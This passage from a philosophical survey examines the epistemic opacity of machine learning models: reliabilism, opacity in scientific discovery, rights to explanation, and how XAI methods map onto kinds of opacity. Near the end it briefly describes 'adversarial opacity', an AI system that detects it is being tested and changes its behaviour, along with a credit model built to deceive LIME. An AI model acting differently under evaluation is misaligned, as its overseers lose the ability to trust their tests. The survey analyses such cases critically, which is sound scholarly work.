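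All this assumes that a network's internal states represent something. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes states that stand for something in the world from states that people call representations because of their role in the network. A pattern of activity might help a network make good predictions without standing for any particular thing, in which case it would have no meaning for researchers to find.

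Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is more optimistic, though about machines' understanding rather than people's. He holds that a system understands a property of the world if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to its target through stable "bridge principles" and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions. But he calls their understanding "symbolically misaligned" with the world, which presumably means that their internal symbols don't correspond neatly to parts of the world. If he is right, a network could have a strong link to the world and still be hard for people to interpret.

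### Where the conceptions overlap

These conceptions are easiest to tell apart by asking whether they can apply to a model that people can read completely.

| Conception | What people lack | Can it apply to a fully readable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Link uncertainty | Evidence that the model's patterns match the phenomenon | Yes, as with the hospital's formula |
| Link opacity | Information about causes, mechanisms or laws | Yes, as with the same formula |
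| Semantic opacity of a model | A usable meaning for its contents or its steps | Only if the meaning doesn't suit the reader's purpose |
| Semantic opacity of an output | A way to interpret it that doesn't rely on the theory in question | Yes, as with the groups of patients |
| Representational opacity | Knowledge of what the internal states refer to | No |

Content opacity and representational opacity largely coincide for neural networks, and both are close to Boge's w-opacity, which means not knowing what a network has learned. The first two differ mainly in emphasis. Facchini and Termine allow that one person may understand an interpretation that another can't, while Humphreys is more concerned that a network might represent something nobody has a concept for. That concern also connects representational opacity with the abstract's sense of semantic opacity, since scientists who lack a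 concept will have trouble naming either a direction inside a network or a group in its output.

Link uncertainty and link opacity overlap when scientists can't tell whether a model describes an actual cause or only a possible one. Both can occur even when a model is readable, so making the model readable isn't enough to remove them.

Facchini and Termine think that access, link and semantic opacity are logically independent but that one can cause another. In the pneumonia project, the researchers didn't know what the network's internal states meant, so they couldn't check whether any of them reflected how hospitals treat asthma. If they had found a direction for "will probably go to intensive care", they would have had a reason to ask what happens to patients who aren't sent there.

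## Whether opacity is a problem, and when

Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Several philosophers think people can likewise use neural networks without knowing how they work. Some argue that people need far less insight into a model than XAI researchers assume, while others think the need depends on what the model is for. Few claim that opacity never matters, so they mostly disagree about which uses require understanding.

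### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek base computational reliabilism on the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. In the same way, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody could check its steps. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a later defence of the view, calls it "externalist", meaning that a belief can be justified by something the believer has not examined.

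Goldman did not require people to show that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, because scientists put a lot of work into exactly this and a theory of justification should make sense of it. They describe four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation: scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis: they build several different models and see whether the models agree.
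- A history of successes and failures: techniques that worked in earlier simulations lend some support to new ones.
- Expert knowledge: experts approve the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within the expected range.

Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic. The first represented individual people and their contacts, while the second divided the population into areas and modelled travel between them. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, but 5 to 10% more people became infected in the second. The comparison therefore supports the predicted timing better than the predicted size.

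Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source of evidence on its own, though climate scientists often have to rely on it because they have too little data for thorough validation. They also require each source to be reliable in turn, and admit they cannot say where this chain ends. Most theories of justification face a similar regress, so it isn't a special reason to reject theirs.

### Reliable diagnoses

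Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. Suppose an algorithm classifies skin lesions, and a second program explains its diagnoses by the size, shape and colour of the mole. A doctor can't assume that the second program describes the first correctly, since it may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency only moves the problem from one program to another, and that evidence of reliability is a better basis for trust.

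Their argument doesn't affect inherently interpretable models, which need no second program to explain them. It also fits badly with reliabilism. If a good record can justify trusting an opaque diagnosis, it could also justify trusting an opaque explanation. The tests of faithfulness suggest that the common explanation methods currently lack such a record, but this is not an objection to transparency in general.

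Durán and Jongsma emphasise that reliability isn't enough to justify a treatment. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer and still have to work out with the patient whether chemotherapy is worth it. According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), they consider it unlikely and undesirable that algorithms will replace physicians altogether.

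A track record may also stop applying without anyone noticing. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear, it gives patients from one postcode the more serious diagnosis. This is correct at first, because a toxic factory there causes severe cancers. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still relies on the postcode, and some patients have surgery they don't need. The mistake is hard to spot because once surgeons have removed a tumour, no one can tell whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. A doctor who knew that the algorithm used the postcode might have asked about the factory much sooner.

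Averages can hide failures even when nothing has changed. An algorithm that diagnoses 9,500 of 10,000 patients correctly could be right for 9,320 of the 9,700 patients in one group (96%) but only 180 of the 300 in another (60%). A patient in the small group has little reason to trust the diagnosis, even though the algorithm is 95% accurate overall. Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. Every process belongs to many types, such as "diagnoses by this algorithm" and "diagnoses by this algorithm of patients under 30", and these may differ in reliability.

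Reliabilists can answer that proper validation includes testing a model under the conditions in which people will use it. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a good history in one field may fail in another. But developers can test only the groups and conditions they think of, and they can use insight into a model to decide which ones to try. This seems to be the main reason reliability and transparency are not simply alternatives. *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly holds that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it makes it harder to ensure a model will work for new patients.

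Grote's other concern in that paper is how well doctors and models make decisions together, which depends on more than the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have a treatable cancer. An opaque model detects 95 of the cancers, but doctors act on only 80% of its warnings, so 76 patients get treatment. A readable model detects 90, and doctors act on 90% of its warnings, so 81 patients get treatment. These numbers are invented, and the effect could go the other way. People often trust automated systems too much. Véliz and colleagues call this automation complacency and suggest that transparency might protect against it, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that readable models can make people worse at noticing mistakes.

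### Pursuing the aim directly

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a distinct "black box problem" for researchers to solve. She argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, and that people tend to want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they may overlook other ways to achieve those aims.

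At Anna's bank, this could work without anyone knowing what any neuron in the credit-scoring network does. A regulator who suspects that the network discriminates against women can compare how often it refuses men and women with similar finances. If there is a gap, the bank can change the training data or stop using the network. To justify relying on the scores, the bank can check how many past borrowers with each score repaid.

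This works well when people know what they are looking for. The pneumonia researchers did not suspect that their data made asthma look protective until they read a rule-based model. Without a readable model or a good explanation, a regulator would have to guess which groups the network treats badly. Even if each of the 40 facts in an application were a yes or no, there would be 780 pairs of facts and 9,880 combinations of three to examine. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, roughly 490 of the combinations of three would show a gap by chance alone.

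Krishnan could reply that explanation methods also miss things, and that a combination of audits may catch more faults than a saliency map does. That may well be true, but some aims include understanding, and nothing can substitute for it. A scientist who wants to know why patients die needs more than a guarantee that the predictions are accurate. Krishnan's argument is therefore most convincing as advice to name the aim first and then ask whether it requires insight into the model.

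### Opaque models as guides to discovery

Scientists may be able to use a model they don't understand, even when their aim is to understand the world. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they support it. Opacity is a problem when a network's output is itself the finding, because scientists then need reasons to believe the output, and opacity makes those reasons harder to give. If the output only suggests where to look, they can justify what they find by other means.

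Duede's first case comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, properties that stay the same when someone bends the knot without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but had no clear idea how. Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that there was a connection.

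They then measured how strongly the network's error responded to each input. Three quantities stood out: the real and imaginary parts of the "meridional translation" μ, and the "longitudinal translation" λ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. Their first conjecture about it turned out to have counterexamples, so they revised it and proved the following for every hyperbolic knot K:

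|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is the volume, and inj is the injectivity radius. The theorem limits the difference between twice the signature and the slope. Its proof doesn't involve the network, so it would be equally valid if the idea had come from somewhere else.

One could object that the mathematicians opened the black box a little, because they used a gradient method to measure the effect of each input. Duede replies that they could have found the same three quantities by training networks on different sets of inputs and comparing the results, and that the proof doesn't depend on how they found them. Both points seem right, but they concern only whether the result is justified. The gradient method still made the discovery faster, so XAI can be useful in science even where opacity doesn't harm the result.

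In his second case, DeVries and colleagues divided the ground into tiles and trained a network to predict which would have an aftershock within a year of an earthquake. They measured success by the probability that a tile with an aftershock gets a higher score than a tile without one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The network achieved 0.85 and the best available theory 0.583. They then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that a theory built on these measures can be tested like any other, whether or not the network represents them internally.

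This case is less convincing than the first. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported in *Nature* that a single neuron with two adjustable parameters predicted aftershocks as well as the original network, which had more than 13,000. That doesn't refute Duede's claim about justification and may even support it, since other scientists could examine the physics without relying on the network. But it means the opaque model was unnecessary, and its high score was weaker evidence of hidden complexity in earthquakes than it seemed.

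Duede's conclusion is also much narrower than that of Durán and Jongsma. He thinks that success on held-out data falls short of what most sciences require of a finding, and that nobody has yet established another account of reliability that would meet that requirement. He therefore accepts that scientists need transparency when they treat a network's outputs as findings, as with predicted protein structures. A reliabilist would presumably answer that biologists can compare those structures with experimental results.

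His argument doesn't support opaque decisions about people. When the bank refuses Anna, it doesn't treat the score as a conjecture and look for independent proof, and it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

### Whether people are any more transparent

If the bank did not use a network, a loan officer would decide, and nobody can see how a loan officer's brain reaches a decision. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. We normally accept a person's decision if they can explain it by what they believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should be of a similar kind, and needn't describe the system's internal structure.

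Søgaard argues that neural networks are, in practice, less opaque than people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes to her because his breathing is shallow and infrequent at night, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He noticed her looking at his eyebrows and suspects they influenced her, but there is no good way to find out. Mary may not know herself, and she may have forgotten the earlier patients. With a neural network, engineers could print out every calculation behind the diagnosis and, if they had kept records, every step of the network's training.

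He is right that engineers have better access to a network than anyone has to Mary's brain. But that access doesn't guarantee understanding, and he acknowledges that the calculations are too complex to grasp. It may be more useful to compare how the network and Mary can be tested. Engineers can show a network the same patient a thousand times with different eyebrows. The same test wouldn't work on Mary, because she would remember Eric after the first visit.

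Uwe Peters (2022) raises another objection to the comparison in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*. People who give reasons for a decision often then regulate their own behaviour to fit those reasons. Suppose a loan officer tells Anna that he refused her because of her irregular income. If the next applicant also has an irregular income, the officer will feel some pressure to refuse that person too, or to explain the difference. His stated reason may have been a poor account of his thinking, but it becomes a better guide to what he will do. A LIME explanation of Anna's score doesn't change the network, which may approve the next applicant with an irregular income for reasons nobody has noticed. Peters therefore warns that explanations that sound like human reasons may mislead people into expecting a consistency that the system lacks.

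How much this matters depends on how often people act in line with the reasons they give. Mary's patients would be no better off if she sincerely denied any interest in eyebrows. A bank could also commit itself on the network's behalf by publishing the reason it gave Anna, testing whether the network treats similar applicants the same way, and retraining it if it doesn't. Regulation of this kind is possible, but the bank or someone else has to carry it out.

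There are other reasons for a stricter standard. If one loan officer has an odd prejudice, Anna can try another branch, but the same network may decide at every branch and repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The bank could also use a readable model, which may predict about as well as the network for data such as credit records. If it does, the bank can't defend the network by pointing out that its staff are opaque too.

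### How much is at stake

Much of this disagreement is about how good the evidence for a model has to be. Sullivan argues in her chapter on values that evidence alone can't settle this. She starts from *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, which Richard Rudner and Carl Hempel discussed in the 1950s and 1960s. These errors can have very different consequences, so scientists have to consider how bad each would be.

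Simple decision theory makes the point precisely. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, a the cost of accepting it if it is false, and r the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the hypothesis has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pr. Accepting is better when

p > a/(a + r)

If wrongly accepting the hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a probability just above 50% is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 95%. A hospital might face a similar imbalance when deciding whether some pneumonia patients can safely recover at home, since wrongly sending patients home could lead to deaths, while wrongly admitting them would take up beds. The hospital can't determine from data on pneumonia how to weigh lives against beds.

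Sullivan applies this to link uncertainty. Scientists have to judge when they have enough evidence connecting a model to the world, and that judgement depends on what would happen if they were wrong. So two equally opaque models with equally good evidence may not be equally acceptable.

Values also affect what counts as an explanation. Sullivan compares COMPAS, the score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with an invented medical system called HRisk+. Private companies own both and keep them secret. She treats both as opaque products of machine learning and supposes that both use a person's postcode. (Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand, but the comparison doesn't depend on this.)

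| | COMPAS | HRisk+ |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | A judge deciding on parole | A doctor choosing patients for extra screening or a medical trial |
| Why the postcode predicts the outcome | The way police work there leads to more arrests | An old polluted site there causes cancer |
| Is "people from your area have a higher risk" an adequate explanation? | No | Yes |

Patients expect doctors to reason from groups, but a prisoner could fairly object that a judge should consider what he himself is likely to do, not what his neighbours do. Sullivan says nobody would be surprised if a doctor based a decision on what worked for your identical twin, but a judge couldn't base a sentence on what your twin did. She argues that a judge's explanation has to connect the statistics to something that matters for fairness and to this person in particular. She doesn't say that judges may never use a postcode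 as evidence.

However, the two cases differ in more than values. The polluted site causes what the doctor worries about, while the policing affects arrests and may have nothing to do with how many crimes people commit. The judge's explanation is therefore flawed partly because the link between the model and the world is weak. To isolate the role of values, one would have to suppose that living in the area did make people more likely to commit crimes. Many people would still find the judge's explanation unfair, so Sullivan's conclusion probably holds, but it rests on a smaller difference than her example suggests.

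The medical explanation may also be less adequate than she thinks. Véliz and colleagues describe almost the same case, involving a closed factory, in which the doctor needed to know why the postcode predicted cancer in order to notice when it stopped doing so.

For some purposes, opacity is no obstacle. Online shops such as Amazon tell customers that "people who bought this product also bought this other one". If the purpose is only to increase trust or sales, the company can test which wording works best, whether or not it describes the algorithm correctly. This is slightly alarming, because an explanation can easily succeed by its provider's standards without informing the recipient.

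Sullivan goes further and suggests that the stakes affect whether someone *understands* a decision. Two people, Zoe and Thijs, use a website that recommends flats because "users like you" chose them. Thijs has six months to find a flat and has never faced discrimination. Zoe needs one quickly, and she suspects that "like you" might refer to her nationality. According to Sullivan, Zoe must be able to answer more questions than Thijs about what the system would have shown her in other circumstances before she counts as understanding its recommendations.

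It seems more natural to say that Zoe and Thijs understand the website equally well but that Zoe needs to understand it better. Thijs would surely not understand the website any less after learning that he had to move out next week. Either way, the website should give Zoe more information than "users like you".

Sullivan's companion article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), separates two effects of higher stakes. Scientists need stronger evidence that the model fits the world (the *external* opacity problem) and more transparency about the inferences the model makes (the *internal* one). She argues that both problems arise even if the researchers' interests stay the same. The internal problem matters for her wider position because better evidence about the world can't always make up for ignorance of the model. In Zoe's case, no study of the housing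 market would reveal whether the website used her nationality.

### What people are owed

Opacity can hide errors or leave questions unanswered. Some philosophers argue that it can also wrong people even when a model makes no errors. Suppose Anna's score is accurate, so that 79.4% of applicants with her score fail to repay. The bank has reason to refuse her, but she still doesn't know what counted against her or what she could do about it.

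In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation, independent of any law. She bases it on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent your interests to the people who decide about you and to act on them. Part of this interest concerns the future, since Anna can choose what to change before she applies again if she knows how the bank decides. It also concerns the past, because she can't point out a mistake or hold anyone responsible without knowing what happened. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is especially important when institutions have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

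The right covers two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation gives the rules and the facts about Anna that led to the refusal. A normative explanation gives the reasons the bank's rules are justified, for example that past missed payments are a good sign of future ones. Neither requires a list of the model's weights. On Vredenburgh's view, a right exists only if the interest it protects is important enough to justify the burden on others, so she also has to show that this burden isn't too great.

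Bram Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opaque algorithms can undermine people's autonomy whenever they are used for life-changing decisions, even if nobody is treated unfairly. To shape our lives according to our own goals, we need to know roughly what causes what. If Anna hopes to buy a house in three years, she has to decide whether to look for a steadier job, pay off her debts or move. If an opaque model decides whether she gets a mortgage, she can't tell which of these would help.

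The bank could give Anna a counterfactual explanation without interpreting the network's weights, by telling her that an income of 32,600 euros would have been enough. That would help, which suggests that the wrong lies more in the missing explanation than in the unreadable weights. But this explanation is only true of the current network. If the bank retrains it next year, Anna may reach that income and be refused again. To plan three years ahead, she needs to know something more stable about how the bank decides.

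These arguments also apply to human decisions. A committee that turns people down without giving reasons leaves them in the same position as an opaque algorithm would, so Vredenburgh and Vaassen can agree with Zerilli and colleagues that people and algorithms should meet the same standard.

The moral case is weaker when accuracy matters more to the person than control. A patient with a suspected tumour might reasonably prefer an opaque model to a readable one that detects fewer cancers. Véliz and colleagues, however, imagine an opaque algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain an extra year of life is worth, and the patient might judge this differently. If neither the patient nor the doctor can find out what the algorithm's judgement is, it is doubtful that the patient can give informed consent. Part of the remedy is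 fairly simple. The developers can tell the doctor what they trained the model to maximise, even if they don't know how it does so.

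## One concept of opacity or many

A doctor who knows what a model was trained to maximise may still not know how it works, what it has learned or whether its training data suit a particular patient. Philosophers disagree about whether a single concept of opacity covers all these gaps. Some think the meaning of "opacity" depends on who uses the word and why, while others try to define every form of opacity in terms of one basic notion.

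### The case for several concepts

Facchini and Termine argue that opacity is a plural concept and that what people mean by it depends on their purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. Their evidence is that different fields judge the same models differently. Engineers usually find deep networks more opaque than simple rules, some vision scientists find deep networks less opaque, and a molecular biologist may find both equally opaque.

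The vision scientists rely on a disputed comparison between networks and brains. Greif describes deep networks as intentionally unlike biological ones. Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, accepts the likeness but concludes from it that people struggle to understand modern networks much as they struggle to understand brains. A vision scientist could answer that a network at least shows that such a structure is enough to recognise objects, even if nobody can follow how it does so.

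Differing judgements don't prove that there are several concepts, though. A suitcase can be heavy for a child and light for a weightlifter, yet "heavy" means the same thing in both cases. The scientists' different aims support pluralism better. The engineer wants to understand the network, the vision scientist the brain and the biologist a disease. Making the network simpler might satisfy the engineer but would not help the biologist.

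Pluralists can also point out that access, link and semantic opacity are logically independent. For example, the bank's secret decision tree is access-opaque to Anna, although every question in it has a clear meaning. This shows that the forms differ, but they could still fall under one concept, just as iron deficiency and vitamin C deficiency are independent but are both deficiencies.

### Defining everything through understanding

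For Fleisher, what all forms of opacity have in common is a lack of understanding. He thinks the confusion over terms in XAI would largely disappear if researchers defined them as follows:

- A model is *interpretable* for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- A model is *transparent* to a stakeholder under exactly the same condition.
- A model is *explainable* to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with an XAI method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the model made its decision.

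He also gives a sufficient condition for understanding why something happened. A person understands it if they accept an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when someone changes another and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the bank tells Anna how her score depends on her income. If she accepts this and can work out how much more she would have to earn to be approved, she has some understanding of the refusal. An engineer who knows how the network combines Anna's income with her other details understands the refusal better.

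This account unites Burrell's three sources of opacity, because secrecy, a lack of technical training and the mismatch between people and machines all prevent somebody from understanding a model. It also explains why a clerk and an engineer can disagree about whether a model is opaque without either being wrong, as enough understanding for one may not be enough for the other.

However, the definitions miss some practical differences. The secret tree and the large network both count as uninterpretable for Anna, but publishing them would help her only with the tree. The definitions also cover only models and their decisions. If a biologist fully understands a decision tree but the tree explains nothing about the disease, the definitions don't count this as a problem.

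One could repair this by always saying what a person fails to understand, whether a calculation, a model's training or a disease. Most conceptions of opacity would then fit Fleisher's approach, differing only in what is not understood. Humphreys' conception still wouldn't fit, because he defines opacity as a lack of knowledge. Beisbart's imaginary scientist Susan knows every step of a simulation without understanding its result, so the simulation is transparent to her on Humphreys' definition but opaque if opacity is a lack of understanding.

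### Properties of systems and situations of people

The ambiguity Greif noticed, between opacity as a property of a system and opacity as a person's situation, also appears in the definitions. *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability* (Herrera, Gama and colleagues, 2026) calls opacity a structural feature of complex models, which can resist stable human understanding even when every detail is specified. Zednik, by contrast, holds that a system is opaque only to someone, never in itself. These views are less opposed than they sound, because opacity depends on both the system and the person trying to understand it. It can be reduced by making the system easier to understand or by giving the person better tools for understanding it.

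Whether opacity looks like a technical problem that researchers can solve depends, according to Greif, on which of two conditions they consider more important.

One is *computational tractability*. Each operation in a computer model is simple, but the model may combine too many for anyone to follow. Most XAI researchers hope to reduce this complexity or summarise it. They may find it hard to say how much simpler a model has to become because, as *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) points out, model complexity has no universal definition.

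The other condition is the *universality* of the computational method. A computer can use the same few operations to model the weather, a borrower or a board game. The maker of a mechanical model of the solar system chooses each ball to stand for a planet. Greif compares the parts of such models to brush strokes, a single one of which may depict something. A computer's operations are more like letters, which mean nothing until they form words. A multiplication by 0.37 could belong to a weather forecast or a credit score, so even someone who followed every operation would need outside information to find out what the model represents.

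This fits Ahmed's experiment, in which Claude could tell from a network's weights which outputs belonged together but got their names wrong.

Universality can't be the whole explanation, because climate models run on the same kind of computer but their variables have clear meanings. Greif allows for such differences when he contrasts deep networks with models based on *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Researchers design these models so that parts of their structure correspond to the process in the brain, which gives them a starting point for interpreting the results.

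If universality is an obstacle as well as complexity, researchers might understand a network's workings completely and still have to look elsewhere for what it represents, whereas if complexity were the only obstacle, they could expect to learn what it represents by making its workings clear.

### Shallow, standard and deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, doubts that opacity raises one overarching question that a single theory could answer. He starts from a particular social problem, the protection of personal data, and asks who lacks the knowledge needed to justify a decision, which leads him to three kinds of opacity.

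*Shallow opacity* affects only the users of a system or the people it decides about. If the bank tells Anna only that "the system has decided" but could find out the reasons, the opacity results from the bank's power over her. *Standard opacity* also affects the experts, who cannot explain the outcome even after research. Müller considers it specific to machine learning. *Deep opacity* exists when nobody could answer a question, however much they knew and however carefully they had designed the algorithm.

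Müller's questions are about data. Before Anna agrees to let the bank use her records, she might ask what anyone could infer from them, or whether someone could identify her after the bank removed her name. Müller argues that nobody can justify an answer. Experts can find out what one method reveals about one dataset, but not what future methods might reveal or what someone could learn by combining the records with others. Nationality usually reveals little about a person, but a rare one might be enough to identify Anna and link her to everything else in the records. If nobody can tell her the main consequences of agreeing, she can't give informed consent.

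Müller sees this as a threat to XAI because he thinks people want XAI so they can justify decisions they base on AI. An explanation of the bank's network would describe what that network did with the records, but it couldn't justify a promise about what other systems will be able to do with them.

This seems to be a much greater threat to informed consent than to XAI. Explaining why one network refused Anna on one occasion doesn't require a forecast of every future analysis. XAI conflicts more directly with privacy, though. For instance, a list of the past borrowers who influenced her score could reveal something about them.

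Deep opacity may also be avoidable if people act early enough. Müller describes local differential privacy, a promising technique that adds randomness as the data are collected. Suppose a bank asks 10,000 borrowers whether they have ever hidden a debt, and 20% have. Each borrower secretly tosses a coin. Half tell the truth, which produces 1,000 yeses, and the other half answer at random, which produces about 2,500 more. The bank can subtract the random yeses it expects and estimate that 1,000 of the 5,000 truthful borrowers, or 20%, have hidden a debt.

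A "yes" from any one borrower triples the odds that this person hid a debt, from 1:4 to 3:4. No method, including future ones, can extract more than this from the answer. Müller's claim therefore applies to ordinary records that a bank already holds, but not to all possible data.

### Shorter and longer lists

Some recent work uses fewer conceptions. *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025) concentrates on semantic opacity and mechanistic opacity. A network is semantically opaque when it is hard to work out what its learned representations mean, and mechanistically opaque when it is hard to describe how its parts interact to produce its behaviour. The project pairs the first problem with concept-based explanations and the second with mechanistic interpretability. It treats causal reliability as a separate but related issue. These three concerns roughly correspond to semantic, access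 and link opacity. The list suits researchers who have full access to a model, but it leaves out secrecy and the opacity of training.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adapts Burrell's approach to AI governance and identifies six forms of opacity, three of them new. Regulatory opacity arises when standards bodies translate general norms into technical requirements. Self-referential opacity arises when a company oversees itself. Adversarial opacity arises when an AI system detects that someone is testing it and changes its behaviour.

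The adversarial form of opacity adds something substantial, because the other conceptions assume that a model stays the same while people examine it. The credit model designed to fool LIME is similar, but there a company plans the deception. In the adversarial form, the system itself adapts to what its overseers disclose, so disclosure can make the problem worse.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity. This is a practical reason to distinguish forms of opacity that need different remedies, even if they all amount to a lack of understanding.

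### Which methods act on which opacity

Facchini and Termine leave the matching of XAI methods to the forms of opacity for future work. The table matches them roughly, based on what each method can show. Conceptions share a row when mostly the same methods apply to them.

| Conception | What is hidden | From whom | Can anyone remove it? | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, shallow opacity | The rule, code or data | Outsiders | Yes | Disclosure, audits and, in part, counterfactual explanations |
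| Lack of technical literacy | What the code does | Laypeople | Yes | Teaching, expert help |
| Access opacity | The place and role of parts of the data, training or model | Any stakeholder | Depends on the cause | Disclosure, teaching or mechanistic interpretability |
| Epistemic opacity | At least one relevant step of a process | A given person at a given time | Not in practice if there are too many steps | Shorter computations, or formulas that replace them |
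| Structural and run opacity | How code carries out an algorithm, or what happened in one run | Even people with full access | Usually | Code review, logs, checks of the data |
| Mismatch, standard opacity, functional opacity, inference-opacity | How the model gets from inputs to outputs | Everyone, including experts | Partly | Interpretable models, mechanistic interpretability; LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals for single predictions |
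| h-opacity, training-opacity, learning opacity | How training changes the weights | Everyone, including designers | Partly, and some perhaps never | Influence functions, training experiments, theories of training |
| w-opacity, representational opacity, semantic opacity of a model | What the model has learned, or what its parts mean | Often everyone, including experts | Partly, unless people lack the concepts | Data planing, concept probes, sparse autoencoders, patching |
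| Semantic opacity of an output | What a result means scientifically | Scientists without a settled theory | With new theory or evidence | Independent experiments |
| Link uncertainty, link opacity | Evidence for the link to the world, or information about causes, mechanisms and laws | Scientists and users | Often, by studying the world | Trials, experiments, causal models |
| Deep opacity | Everything the data could reveal | Everyone | Only by design, in advance | Differential privacy |

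Gim (2026), in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, makes a claim that the table can help to test. Gim uses Boge's distinction between h-opacity and w-opacity to argue that many XAI methods make a model's computation more visible but leave the structure of what it has learned largely unexplained. (The abstract has the methods "reduce computational visibility", which is presumably a slip.)

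The claim about learned structure holds for the most widely used methods. LIME, sampling-based SHAP and counterfactual searches need only a model's outputs, so they can't distinguish two networks that give the same outputs but represent borrowers differently inside. They can still reveal something about what a model has learned when the input features are meaningful, as when LIME showed that the classifier recognised wolves by snow.

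The claim does not apply to most current research. In the review by Moshkovitz and colleagues, concept-based explanations and mechanistic interpretability together accounted for far more papers than feature attribution. Researchers in those two areas often try to find out what a network has learned, though so far with partial success.

The other half of Gim's claim fits the table less well. Boge's h-opacity concerns how a network changes during training, and LIME and SHAP reveal nothing about that. They describe how the finished model's output depends on its inputs, without showing the steps of its computation. This gives a limited, local view of what Søgaard calls inference-opacity. Boge's two categories don't cover this separately, so it looks as if the common methods must reduce one of the two.

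Researchers who look inside networks have the opposite gap. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that they have mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and that much work remains to explain how and why these mechanisms form. A full account of the circuit that identifies spiders would reduce w-opacity but would not explain how training produced the circuit.

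Gim concludes that strong trust based on explanations requires access to the learned structures that produce a model's outputs. That is plausible, but it doesn't refute Durán and Formanek, who base trust on a record of reliable results.

### Different words for the same thing

Some of the apparent variety is only in the names. *Data over dialogue* (2025) renames Burrell's three forms of opacity intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch, but changes little else. Most philosophers call opacity agent-relative, while Doboszewski and Elder use "perspectival" for opacity that arises only for some users.

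The terms for opacity in training are close in meaning but not identical. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks only how the data produced the parameters, whereas Stein and Raidl also ask, for example, why training slows down or what kind of solution it reaches. Influence functions might therefore reduce training-opacity a little without answering most of Stein and Raidl's questions.

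Using one term for several meanings is more confusing. Boge defined h-opacity in terms of how a network learns, but Greif describes it as having no insight into how a model operates. Sullivan used "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Fleisher uses it to mean not knowing how a model's components relate to the features of the world they track, which is closer to representational opacity. A clinical trial might reduce link uncertainty in Sullivan's sense without revealing anything about the network's components.

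Even the terms "in practice" and "in principle" can mislead. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls a model opaque in practice when it has too many connections for anyone to examine, and attributes opacity in principle to the way such systems form their own models of patterns in data. Humphreys would call the first case *essentially* opaque, although he is also describing what people can do in practice.

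### Disagreements that remain

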